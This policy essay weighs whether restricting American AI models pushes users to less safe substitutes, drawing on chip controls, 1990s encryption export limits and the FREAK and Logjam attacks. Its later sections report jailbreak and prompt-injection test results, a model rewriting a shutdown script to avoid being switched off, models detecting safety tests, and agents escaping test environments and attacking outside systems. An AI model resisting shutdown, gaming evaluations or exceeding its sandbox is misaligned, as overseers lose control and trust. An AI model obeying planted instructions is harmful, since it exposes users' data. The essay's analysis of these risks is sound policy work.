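A company can file more patents while its business shrinks. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that companies on the Entity List, Commerce's main list, lost 58% of their revenue, 33% of their employees and 36% of their assets compared with similar companies. Most of these effects lasted, but the companies' solvency did not change significantly, so the controls seem to have made them smaller without putting them out of business. Some listed companies may have moved work to new affiliates, which would look like a loss in this data. Still, a loss of more than half of revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls only make rivals stronger.

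CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* is a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales, but considers a lost sale to Huawei minor compared with a foreign company stepping in to sell China the same thing. On this view, the ASML episode shows that Washington should have brought the Dutch in sooner. The argument is good for chipmaking machines, which very few companies make, but much weaker for AI models, because the main alternative suppliers are in China and Washington can't ask Beijing to restrict them.

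Companies in friendly countries can also gain from a control. In *Decoupling Risks*, a paper for ITIF, Long (2025) modelled a complete break in the semiconductor trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain a combined $62 billion or so, and those in mainland China about $9 billion. ITIF wants fewer chip controls, and the model covers an extreme case. If users who left American AI models followed the same pattern, most would switch to providers in friendly countries, and safety arbitrage would be a much smaller problem than lost American sales. The OpenRouter data suggest otherwise, since the models gaining most there are Chinese.

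### Chinese models on American chips

Outside China, Chinese AI models run mainly on American chips, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026). American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and American-owned data centres rent those chips to companies that run Chinese models for customers around the world. At least 16 such companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

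Because the models are open-weight, someone else can supply the computing power, so DeepSeek can reach a customer in Brazil even when it is short of chips at home. Chinese developers can earn money from this too. Moonshot, for example, requires any company that makes more than $20 million a year from serving Kimi K3 to negotiate terms with it.

Chip controls may therefore slow the training of Chinese models while doing little to stop people abroad from using existing ones. Bresnick sees a contradiction in the Trump administration's policy, since the administration promotes exports of American chips but also wants the world to use American models. If Washington ordered American data centres to stop running DeepSeek, a customer in Brazil could move to a host in another country, quite possibly one that uses the same Nvidia chips.

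## What export limits on encryption did to buyers and to security

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit exports of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone could copy this software, much as anyone can now copy DeepSeek's models. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so officials limited the strength of encryption in exported products. Foreign customers of American software companies got weaker protection than Americans were allowed to have, while companies in Britain, Germany and Israel were selling stronger products.

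### Why a 40-bit key was weak

Encryption software scrambles a message using a number called a key. A key's length is its number of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A 2-bit key can only be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so an eavesdropper needs at most four guesses to find it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the longest that companies could easily export, has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion.

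In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days using one $83,000 graphics computer. It tried more than 830,000 keys a second, a speed at which trying all 1.1 trillion possible keys takes about 15 days and finding the right one takes half that on average. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA had broken a 40-bit message, also in eight days, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers.

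Both cases come from the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence experience. The table shows how long the student's computer would have needed to break longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
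| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years |

An attacker with a thousand such computers could have tried every 56-bit key in under three years, so 56 bits was not safe for long either. No realistic number of computers could have tried every 128-bit key in a useful time. The committee found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

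### Rules that companies could not plan around

The 40-bit limit was easy to understand, but a company needed a licence from the State Department to export anything stronger. The department treated encryption as a munition under ITAR and decided on licences case by case.

This process failed most of the six tests of predictability. Officials had no deadline for a decision. They did not have to explain a refusal, and sometimes could not, because the reasons were classified. No independent body heard appeals. The detailed conditions for the 40-bit exemption first appeared in a State Department newsletter, and the department could change them without asking for public comment.

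One American company wanted permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts told it that approval would be a "rubber-stamp" matter, but more than a year later it was still waiting. Officials said they decided most applications within a few weeks, which was probably true, but they started counting only when a company formally applied. By then the company had already spent much longer negotiating with the NSA over what to change in the product.

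It wasn't clear what counted as an export. The committee found no formal answer to whether an American who put encryption software on a website had exported it if a Norwegian downloaded it. A 1994 State Department letter suggested that the American would not be breaking the rules if the file was in a folder whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice that the software was only for people in the United States and Canada.

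Companies couldn't tell exactly where the export limits lay, so they stayed well within them. One avoided building its product in separate modules, in case officials worried that a foreign customer would swap in stronger encryption. Another removed all the cryptography from a product, even the part that checks who a user is, though the rules allowed that part. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

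There is a case for vague rules. The National Research Council notes that companies tend to go right up to a clear limit and look for ways around it, and that officials may not be able to list in advance everything they would want to stop. But a system that relies on officials' judgement needs companies to trust those officials. Almost every industry representative who gave evidence complained of unpredictability, and some companies would speak only in confidence because they feared that speaking openly would hurt their next licence application.

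The conditions also kept changing, mainly because the government wanted "key recovery", in which someone keeps a copy of the key, or a way to rebuild it, so that the authorities can obtain it. In August 1995 the Clinton administration proposed freer exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if companies arranged for suitable people to hold copies. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products without key recovery, but only if they filed a plan to develop and market products that had it, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. That permission was due to expire on 1 January 1999. By September 1999 the administration had announced a much looser policy, so a company that had spent three years building key recovery to meet the government's demands had largely wasted its money.

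### What buyers could get abroad

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999) found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier version of the survey had found in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used ciphers that allow keys of 112 bits or more. The George Washington University team searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asked for information on mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that wanted looser rules, paid for part of the research.

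A buyer who could get only 40-bit encryption from an American company could therefore get 128-bit encryption from a German one. This regulatory arbitrage did not reduce the buyer's own security and often improved it. In the earlier formula, r was below 1, so each customer who left reduced the total harm.

Some foreign products were weaker than their labels suggested. The National Research Council committee read the brochures and manuals of several and found basic mistakes. One British product used a respectable 56-bit cipher but made the key from a password the user chose. The password could be as short as one character, and the product accepted only letters and digits and ignored capitals. A six-character password of that kind has 36⁶ possible values, about 2.2 billion, and the student's computer could have tried them all in 44 minutes at the same speed. A properly made 40-bit key from an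 American company would have protected the product's buyers better.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that customers had no way to check how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one over an American one that only looked weaker. This was safety arbitrage by accident, but it was probably not the usual result. The committee had no reason to think that specialised American products were any better made than foreign ones, and Hoffman's team, some of whom had been buying and downloading foreign products for years, judged the average quality comparable.

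American officials would have measured safety differently. They wanted to keep strong encryption away from the people whose messages they intercepted, so a drug smuggler who bought a strong Swiss cipher was a loss to them because the cipher was strong. By that standard the limits had some success. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs such as word processors, where most people would have used it. Lotus, an American software company that opposed the rules, conceded in 1996 that they had succeeded by one important measure, since encryption was not yet in mass use worldwide.

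Indifference may explain much of the low use of encryption abroad, since Americans rarely used it either, though they were free to buy any they liked. The export limits also had no effect on the major powers, which built their own ciphers.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 count. They conclude from the earlier survey that the limits did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count alone can't show this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the limits, and a listed product may have hardly any users. Still, a determined buyer clearly had many products to choose from.

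*Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier and colleagues, 2016) found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The 1999 survey had found 805 foreign products, but the lower figure does not show that foreign companies lost ground after Washington relaxed its rules. The two lists have very few products in common, and Schneier acknowledges that the newer one is incomplete and contains errors. About two-thirds of the organisations selling or giving away encryption were foreign, so buyers still had a wide choice.

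### The weaker product at home

The export rules did not limit what companies could sell to Americans, but many Americans still got weak encryption. Netscape made two versions of its browser, which was then among the most popular. The boxed version sold in American shops could use 128-bit keys, but the internet version was limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was so much easier than going to a shop that most American users had the weak version.

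Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many never would. Writing a second version of a program cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions cost much more. Because American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, many sold a single product that would pass export review. The council's committee concluded that the limits had weakened encryption inside the United States, and the FBI told the committee much the same.

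Some foreign companies sold products that made up for the weak encryption in American exports. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold WebSecure, which sent a browser's traffic through its own software using 128-bit keys. A customer in Dublin could keep an American browser and add European security to it. Other companies advertised directly against American products, and Hoffman and colleagues found websites warning that buying American meant red tape and possibly weak encryption.

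Lotus sold two editions of Notes, a program companies used for email and shared documents. The North American edition had 64-bit encryption, and the edition for everyone else had 40-bit. Foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit encryption, so Lotus, which IBM owned by then, tried to bargain with the U.S. government. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996).

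In January 1996 Charlie Kaufman, one of the people who worked on Notes, posted the company's explanation of the deal to a mailing list, under the title *Re: Lotus Notes*. As Kaufman (1996) set it out, the new international edition worked like this:

1. Notes picks a random 64-bit key for each message.
2. It takes 24 of those bits and encrypts them so that only the US government can read them.
3. It attaches the result to the message.
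4. The recipient's copy of Notes checks that the attachment is there and correct, and refuses to decrypt the message if it isn't.

A thief who intercepted the message had to search all 2⁶⁴ keys. The US government could read 24 of the key's 64 bits and had to search only the other 40, which left about 17 million times fewer keys to try. Foreign customers were therefore much safer from criminals than before, but their protection from the US government had not improved.

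Lotus had announced all this publicly, but many customers missed it. In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sweden had 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff at the defence ministry. Metzger (1997) shared an English translation in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*. Neither the defence ministry's head of data security nor parliament's director had known about the arrangement. The director said that nobody should leave the keys to such information to the US government "or anyone else". In a survey by a Swedish business group, about 60 companies said they did not want keys held in the United States.

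The article describes alarm but mentions no one who gave up Notes. Cloud customers reacted in much the same way after Snowden. The article may also have slightly misled readers about the scheme by saying that Lotus had deposited keys with the Americans. In fact, each message carried 24 bits of its own key, so the American government needed only the message itself, not a store of Swedish keys. That gave Swedish officials who distrusted American promises even more reason to worry.

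### Forecasts of lost sales

American companies said the limits were costing them a lot of money. In 1993 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. Another industry group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, forecast that by 2000 companies could lose $3 billion to $6 billion a year in sales of encryption products and a further $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computers sold with them. But a survey by the National Computer Security Association found known losses of $160 million for 1993, about a fortieth of the Alliance's lower figure.

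The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. If a French firm turns down a $500 office package because its encryption is weak, the seller loses $500, even if the encryption accounts for only $10 of the price. If the firm also disliked the price, it is unclear whether to count the lost sale. No one could count the foreign customers who never approached American companies because they knew a licence would take too long.

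The forecast for 2000 could not be tested, because the government relaxed the rules that January. The limited evidence from earlier years suggests that American companies lost business in particular niches rather than across the market. The 1996 government study found that they still dominated the world software market. The best example of a loss involves Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory panel whose report Hoffman's team reprinted.

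Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue. But banks that came to Brokat for encryption then bought everything else there too, so the American companies lost far more than the encryption was worth. Brokat's case resembles that of the European satellite-parts firm described earlier, which got its start from an American restriction.

Other foreign companies' success had less to do with the limits. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world market for firewalls in 1997 with a 23% share. But 45% of its revenue in early 1999 came from the United States, where customers could buy the strongest American products without a licence.

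### Why the government gave in

Under new rules that the Commerce Department published on 14 January 2000, companies had to submit a product for review before selling it and report on their exports afterwards. Officials kept the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the market for security products had "grown and changed" and the policy was changing with it.

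Lotus had been selling Notes in six kits of different encryption strength, including two for France alone. Customers soon learned from a notice, *US export regulation changes*, that they no longer had to choose among them. The North American edition was now available worldwide except in seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

The department's explanation is probably true but incomplete, because the department was also losing the argument in Congress and in the courts. In 1999 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the PROTECT Act, which would have allowed companies to export strong encryption whenever a foreign product matched it, and House committees were working on their own bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a series of court challenges on free speech grounds. Dan Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had sued in 1995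 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code counts as speech. By acting first, the administration kept its power to review new products and restrict sales to foreign armies, which Congress or a court might have taken away.

The reform made the rules both more predictable and much less strict, so we can't tell from it which change mattered more to foreign buyers. The earlier years give a better clue, because Lotus's customers complained most about the 40-bit limit, the most predictable part of the system. A published 40-bit limit with a fair appeals process would have driven them away almost as fast. The uncertainty mostly hurt the American companies, which couldn't tell what they would be allowed to build. It affected buyers mainly through delays, as it did for satellites.

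### FREAK and Logjam

After the limits ended, the weak encryption they had required remained in software that people used every day. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on which encryption to use through a protocol called TLS (originally SSL). In the 1990s, its designers included deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American companies could sell products abroad. Later versions dropped these options, but many servers kept them switched on in case an old browser still needed them.

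The first attack, FREAK, targeted RSA, a kind of encryption in which a website publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The published key contains a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can read the traffic. Finding the primes is much easier than trying every possible key, so RSA keys have to be far longer than the keys in the table above. Export rules capped them at 512 bits, a size that researchers first broke in 1999. By 2015, breaking a key of that size took a few hours on rented computers.

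Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe the attack, in which the attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance by controlling a wireless network:

1. The browser asks for an ordinary, strong RSA connection.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the website for an export-grade one instead.
3. The website sends back a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine certificate.
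4. The attacker passes the key on. The browser never asked for a weak key, but because of a bug it accepts one.
5. The attacker, who has already broken that key, reads everything the user sends and can change what the user sees.

An attacker could break a server's key in advance because many servers each kept the same key for days. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers did this to the NSA's public website for about $100 and could then insert their own content into its pages. They did not get into the agency's network.

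Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that when researchers announced the attack on 3 March 2015, 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trust still accepted export-grade RSA, as did 9.6% of secure sites among the million most popular domains. Users were at risk only if their browser also had the bug, as Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones did. The attacker also had to intercept the connection between browser and server, so Virus Bulletin thought the attack was a poor tool for ordinary criminals but a cheap and useful one for a foreign intelligence service.

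Logjam, announced two months later, used a flaw in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, which two computers use to agree on a secret key by doing arithmetic with a shared prime number. Export rules had capped the prime at 512 bits. The website signs the prime it sends, but the signature does not cover the grade of encryption, so an attacker can pass off an export-grade prime as a normal one.

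Most websites also used the same few primes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) ran about a week of computation for each of the two most common ones. They then needed about 70 seconds to break each connection that used either prime. The flaw affected 8.4% of secure sites among the top million domains, and 92% of the affected sites used one of those two primes.

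Adrian and colleagues believe that officials chose the export key sizes so that only the NSA could break them. After twenty years of faster computers and better mathematics, a university could break them too. The weak option would not have existed without the rules, but the rules were not the only cause, since programmers wrote the buggy code and administrators left the obsolete option switched on for 15 years.

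As Adrian (2016) notes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, the export rules ended up harming people who use modern encryption. They included Americans visiting American websites, whom the limits were never meant to affect. Customers who had moved to a foreign supplier in 1997 did not cause this harm. The encryption case therefore supports the idea that a restriction can undermine security, but not the claim about AI that the damage comes from users who leave. It also doesn't carry over easily to the June order, because the encryption limits made companies sell a less secure product, whereas Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by adding a filter.

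Many administrators removed the weak options once people knew about them. According to Censys, the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted export-grade RSA fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, although among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. In 2016 Adrian told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 16 years after American rules last gave operators a reason to support it.

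## Whether the substitute models are less safe

Buyers who give up the leading American AI models usually get weaker safeguards, whereas those who gave up American encryption in the 1990s usually got a product at least as strong. How much the weaker safeguards matter depends on what buyers use the model for and who runs it.

A model or its provider can be less safe in five ways that testers can measure, or at least check. The model may help criminals more readily. An attacker may more easily take control of it while it is working for someone else. The developer may do little testing before release, or keep the results private. The service may expose users' data. There may be no monitoring for misuse after release. Data exposure and easy takeover mostly hurt the adopter, who has a reason to consider them before choosing, while the other three mostly hurt other people.

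### Harmful requests

Much of the comparative testing comes from CAISI, which also tested Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants the world to buy American AI. When CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The department's interest in selling American AI is a reason to compare CAISI's results with those of testers who don't share it.

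In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. Attackers with little skill got past them in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

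Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version from August. DeepSeek paid Concordia, a Chinese safety organisation, a fee agreed in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia concluded that safety had improved substantially, but that determined attackers could still lower the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. A tester paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, which makes the finding about attackers more believable.

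Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released just after the June order, did better on some measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working exploit, so a refusal rate on single questions does not reliably predict how a model behaves on long tasks. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

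The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The widest gap is in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). It reports that simple attacks got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and had just spent a summer defending its own safeguards, so the result for Claude should be read with some caution. The GLM-5.3 figures are in line with what others found in Chinese models.

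The results of these comparisons depend on how the testers set up the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added safeguards, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters switched on. That comparison suits a firm that downloads a model and runs it without safeguards, but it overstates the risk for a firm that rents the model from a host with good filters. In Concordia's tests, adding guardrails to DeepSeek's model raised its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk.

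Models also sometimes notice that they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores for this on one measure: 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 39% for GLM 5.1, 60% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and these figures suggest the effect could be at least as large for an American model as for a Chinese one. The effect matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, and much less for jailbreak tests, which check whether the model gives the answer.

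### Hijacked agents

Attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails or web pages it reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the leading American models to follow such instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

Ten months later, none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The two rounds tested different models, so they don't measure a trend exactly. But a firm choosing a Chinese model for agents in late 2026 can get one that resists attacks much better than R1-0528, though it would have to read CAISI's report to know which one.

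### What developers test and publish

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, only 31 had published safety results that matched the specific model, and only nine of the models had them by launch.

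The developers may have tested privately, and the 857 releases presumably include many small variants that few American companies would document separately either. Without the same count for American developers, 3.6% is hard to interpret. Chinese state researchers do test models but publish little about the results. The newsletter ChinAI describes a July 2025 round in which CAICT, a government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk and anonymized most of the results it reported.

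The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both countries. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows each developer's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas.

| Developer | Home country | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B− | C+ | B+ |
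| OpenAI | US | C | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ | D− | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D− | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | C− | F | D |
| xAI | US | F | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D− |

The top three developers on this scale are American, and the Chinese developers fail on risk assessment. But among the developers a Claude customer might switch to, the American developer xAI scores lower than the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Mistral, which is in the European Union, scores lowest.

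The grades measure a company's practices and disclosures much more than the harm its products do. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not return the institute's questionnaire, which probably lowered their grades. A company that builds weaker models and never discusses catastrophe could get an F even if its products cause little harm.

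### Users' data

DeepSeek's own app stores data on servers in China, where the National Intelligence Law applies, according to TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a guide for corporate buyers. Italy's data protection authority, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023, has also ordered a block on the app. A firm that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs the model itself sends the company no data, and a firm that rents the model from an American host only has to trust that host. For data privacy, a self-hosted Chinese model can be safer than Claude, because Anthropic retains Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. But self-hosting won't protect a firm's passwords if an attacker can hijack its agents.

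### What changes when anyone can download the model

Some of the weakness in these tests comes from open weights and would exist whatever country the model came from. Anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. A 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee says this would take a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3. The report argues for action against Chinese AI, but this point isn't contentious. CAISI says its safeguard results only set a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

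The developer of an open model also can't see what users do with it. According to the committee, an open model can pass between products under new names, and even its use inside American companies is hard to track. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the model had been hosted, the provider could at least have closed the account and searched its records for other victims. One case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the attacker would have done just as well with other tools.

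The developer also can't take back an open model after releasing it. Anthropic responded to Amazon's findings with a new filter that applied to every Fable 5 user at once. If someone finds a similar flaw in GLM-5.3, Zhipu can fix the next version but not the copies people already have. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In September 2025, a standards body linked to China's internet regulator also warned that open-sourcing makes repairs harder and helps criminals train "malicious models", tech360.tv reports.

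The danger of a less safe substitute depends on what it can do, and open models trail the best closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's estimate that recent open models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark works for Anthropic, but the figures are AISI's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gets a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. So if an order restricting a closed model does keep a dangerous skill out of reach, it probably does so for about half a year.

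### The case for open weights

Outsiders can test a model with public weights without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. To measure what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could do, CAISI needed versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Researchers in Brazil or Kenya could repeat the GLM-5.2 test but would find it very hard to repeat the tests of the other two models.

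Defenders can also benefit, including the European banks that had no access to Mythos. The company behind GLM-5.3 also launched a service that scans code for security flaws, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help people secure their systems. Nobody has a reliable way to compare the attacks such a model makes easier with the flaws it helps to fix.

A host can also restore many of the safeguards lost when a model's weights are open. An American data centre that rents out DeepSeek can filter every request, keep logs and ban customers, just as Anthropic does. In one of Concordia's tests, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to know it was in a test. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of the filters that American hosts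 use, so a customer can't easily tell which hosts have them.

Closed models can also escape control. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reposted by ChinaTechNews.

### What Chinese developers have promised

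China regulates chatbots quite heavily at home. Since 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules don't cover developers that offer nothing to the public inside China, and they don't protect a firm in São Paulo that downloads a Chinese model's weights.

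Developers seem to put effort into what their regulator checks, which may be part of why the safeguards are uneven. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments required it to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found that it still had none in June 2026. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first. But the wider release followed within weeks, and the safeguards that came with it failed most of Anthropic's tests.

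DeepSeek published its first risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how it sorts new models into three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

1. L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release the weights once the model passes a safety assessment.
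2. L2 models match or beat the strongest open model but not the best closed ones. They need extra analysis and the approval of a new ethics committee.
3. L3 models match the best closed ones. DeepSeek can release them only if the assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

For every model it plans to open-source, DeepSeek will also run tests without the filters it uses on its own servers, because those filters aren't included with the weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This is the right test, and approval for hosted use will no longer cover releasing the weights.

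The tiers' weak point is that they are relative. If a rival publishes a more dangerous open model, the bar for L2 rises, and DeepSeek can release more with less scrutiny. Concordia judged V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, so DeepSeek's current flagship would apparently count as L1 and never reach the committee. DeepSeek could fairly argue that any single release adds little danger when people can already download a stronger model, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the overall level of danger.

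The committee is internal, and Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they cost money. The same doubt applies in America. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

Other Chinese developers have started to restrict what they release. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax says it restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model after the model broke published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure in testing. It will offer those abilities only to a few research institutions inside China. Ma writes for the state-owned Global Times, which wants Chinese firms to look responsible, and no outsider has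 confirmed how well the restrictions work. If they do work, foreign users of MiniMax will face a limit they had no say in, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### Mistral, Cohere and national models

Officials in Europe and Canada mostly wanted to move to Mistral or Cohere, and there is much less evidence about the safety of either. The Future of Life Institute ranks Mistral last in its index, with an F for current harms that partly reflects weak scores on safety benchmarks, and says that Mistral's leaders play down the most serious risks. Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments. But it answers to European regulators, who can demand documents and impose fines, whereas DeepSeek mostly answers to Beijing. Mistral's ranking shows that, at least so far, a company can be under strict rules without being careful.

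The index doesn't rate Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses and will install its models inside a customer's own systems. This suits a bank worried about being cut off, but Cohere can then detect misuse no better than DeepSeek can.

National models such as India's Sarvam are also missing from the index, and nobody seems to have tested them the way CAISI tested GLM-5.2. When a national developer adapts Qwen or another open model, the additional training can weaken refusals, even unintentionally. The most worrying case would be a national model built on something like GLM-5.3.

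### How much riskier, and for which uses

In the earlier formula, r is the foreign provider's riskiness relative to an ordinary American one. The 94% and 8% figures are rates of compliance with malicious requests, which most users never make, so their ratio of about 12 is not a good estimate of r for DeepSeek.

For office text, r is close to 1, because such work rarely triggers safeguards and an attacker can do little by hijacking a model that has no access to the firm's other systems. The remaining risk is mostly data exposure, which is worse with DeepSeek's hosted app and may be better if the firm runs the model itself.

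Hijacking matters for coding agents because they have access to files and passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hijacking causes a tenth of the expected harm from coding agents, and that ordinary bugs cause the rest at the same rate for every model. If the foreign model is 12 times as easy to hijack, r is 0.9 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.1. If it is only twice as easy, r is 1.1. For the better Chinese models of 2026, r is probably closer to 1.1, although CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 can't easily be converted into a ratio.

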